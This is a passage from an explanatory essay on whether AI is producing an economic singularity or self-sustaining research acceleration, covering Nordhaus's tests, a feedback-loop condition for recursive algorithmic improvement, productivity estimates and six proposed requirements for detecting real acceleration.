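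Investment has changed the most. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. This investment helps meet the fifth test, which concerns the total stock of capital. But chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so much of the spending only replaces older equipment. Without the boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would probably have helped other industries grow more.

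Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in both versions but changed part of his argument. In 2015 he thought that consumers' choices could also produce a singularity, if people spent a growing share of their money on the products that improve fastest. By 2017 he had concluded that this could speed up growth but not make it unbounded. Data on US spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 showed a shift toward products that improve more slowly, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

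The tests changed too. Futurism counted seven indicators in the 2015 paper, two of which pointed to a singularity. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes one of the others, which checked whether the prices of investment goods were falling at an accelerating rate relative to wages and found that they weren't. The 2017 list omits this test and includes the one on hidden productivity gains. The journal version came out in 2021.

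### What the tests can miss

In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson accepted the tests in Nordhaus's 2015 paper but criticised its model, because four of the six changes it predicted had gone in the wrong direction. He noted that it was far from the only possible model of a singularity and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better. Nordhaus's results therefore count against a singularity driven by cheap computing capital, but a different process might produce different changes in the data.

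Economic data may also lag behind AI. Nordhaus's figures predate today's language models, and companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or less than half a percent a year.

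AI could have improved enormously during those years without changing these answers. But even with the lag, very fast growth would soon show up in economic data. Suppose AI makes up 0.25 percent of the economy and doubles every year. It adds a quarter of a percentage point to growth in the first year, which is easy to miss, but two points in the fourth. The data could therefore confirm a boom within a few years, though too late to serve as a warning if AI systems improved themselves within months.

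### When AI research feeds itself

In Nordhaus's simulation, computers improve by a fixed 10 percent a year, but an intelligence explosion requires AI to raise that rate. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback between better algorithms and more capable AI would have to be to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the amount of new improvement per year by more than 1 percent, without extra staff or computing power. At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential. Below that, it slows down unless people keep adding researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three numbers:

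return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

If algorithms and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually produces a 1 percent improvement in algorithms. That improvement is worth about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To keep the feedback loop going, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by another 1 percent, so each ECI point must raise it by about 15 percent.

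The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

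A loop of this strength could still speed up progress considerably. At 9 percent per point, a 1 percent improvement leads to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.3 percent and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. A company could therefore double its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has done, and still be below the threshold for runaway growth.

Even 9 percent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, and because research also needs computers for experiments. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, which works out to about 3 percent per point.

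But the 15 percent threshold may be too high. In one of the paper's estimates, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still grew threefold, the return to research would about double and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The conclusion depends on numbers that AI companies know much better than outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI.

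The loop's strength can also change. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Both results suggest AI is becoming more useful to researchers, but neither measures the gain per ECI point.

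AI could instead produce a short growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient would let the company train 1.8 times as many models. Making it infinitely efficient would only double the number. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stop unless AI learned to improve the other step.

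The acceleration could also stay confined to work that a computer can check, such as coding, mathematics and improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would meet their condition for algorithms but might do little for medicine or the rest of the economy.

### Six requirements for a real acceleration

These models and their failures suggest six requirements. The thresholds are judgments, set high so that ordinary fluctuations would rarely reach them:

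| Requirement | Series to use | Threshold | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growth rate rises and keeps rising | Best ECI score, using one version of the index | At least 22 points in one year and 33 in the next | A single jump, like the one in 2024 |
| Output grows faster than inputs | US total factor productivity (output growth beyond what extra labour and capital explain) | An average of 3 percent a year for five years | Recovery from a recession |
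| Discoveries reach users sooner | Share of drugs approved within five years of their first human trial, grouped by starting year | Twice the share for drugs that started in 2010–2015 | An average that omits drugs still in trials |
| Several independent fields speed up | Long series for crop yields, batteries, steel, chips and new drugs | At least three of the five above the 95 percent range of earlier forecasts | Several measures of the same technology |
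| AI causes the speed-up | Randomised comparisons of research teams using older and newer AI | 15 percent more completed research per ECI point | Higher spending, or staff estimates of their own productivity |
| The measure and threshold come first | A dated public record of the data, baseline and method | Published before the results are known | A baseline chosen because it was unusually slow |

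The first threshold requires the pace of progress to rise by about 50 percent twice, starting from the recent 15 ECI points a year. Anthropic's threshold of a sustained doubling is a good test of whether AI has sped up research, but a single rise to a new steady pace could meet it. Because ECI points are arbitrary units, METR's time horizon should show the same pattern. Its doubling time would have to fall from about four months to less than three, and then to less than two.

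Productivity growth of 3 percent a year is three times the average from 2000 to 2014. Total factor productivity may not show a real acceleration at first, because companies often spend heavily on reorganising before they see any benefit.

Drug approvals are a slow test of acceleration, because researchers could not assess drugs that enter human trials in 2027 until 2032. Regulators could also shorten the wait by relaxing their rules, so a faster approval would count as a sign of acceleration only if the evidence that the drug works and is safe were just as good.

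One unusually fast field is weak evidence of a general acceleration. If each of five fields has a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding its forecast range by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 12 percent, and the chance that at least three do is about 1 in 7,000. These figures assume that the fields are independent. An economic boom or a fall in energy prices can help all of them at once, so the true chance that three exceed their ranges is somewhat higher.

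Randomised comparisons are necessary because people misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. A survey would not have detected this error, though newer tools may well have reversed the slowdown since. These comparisons should also measure finished research that others can check, not lines of code. If better data change the estimated threshold of 15 percent, researchers should revise it before the next comparison.

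In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.
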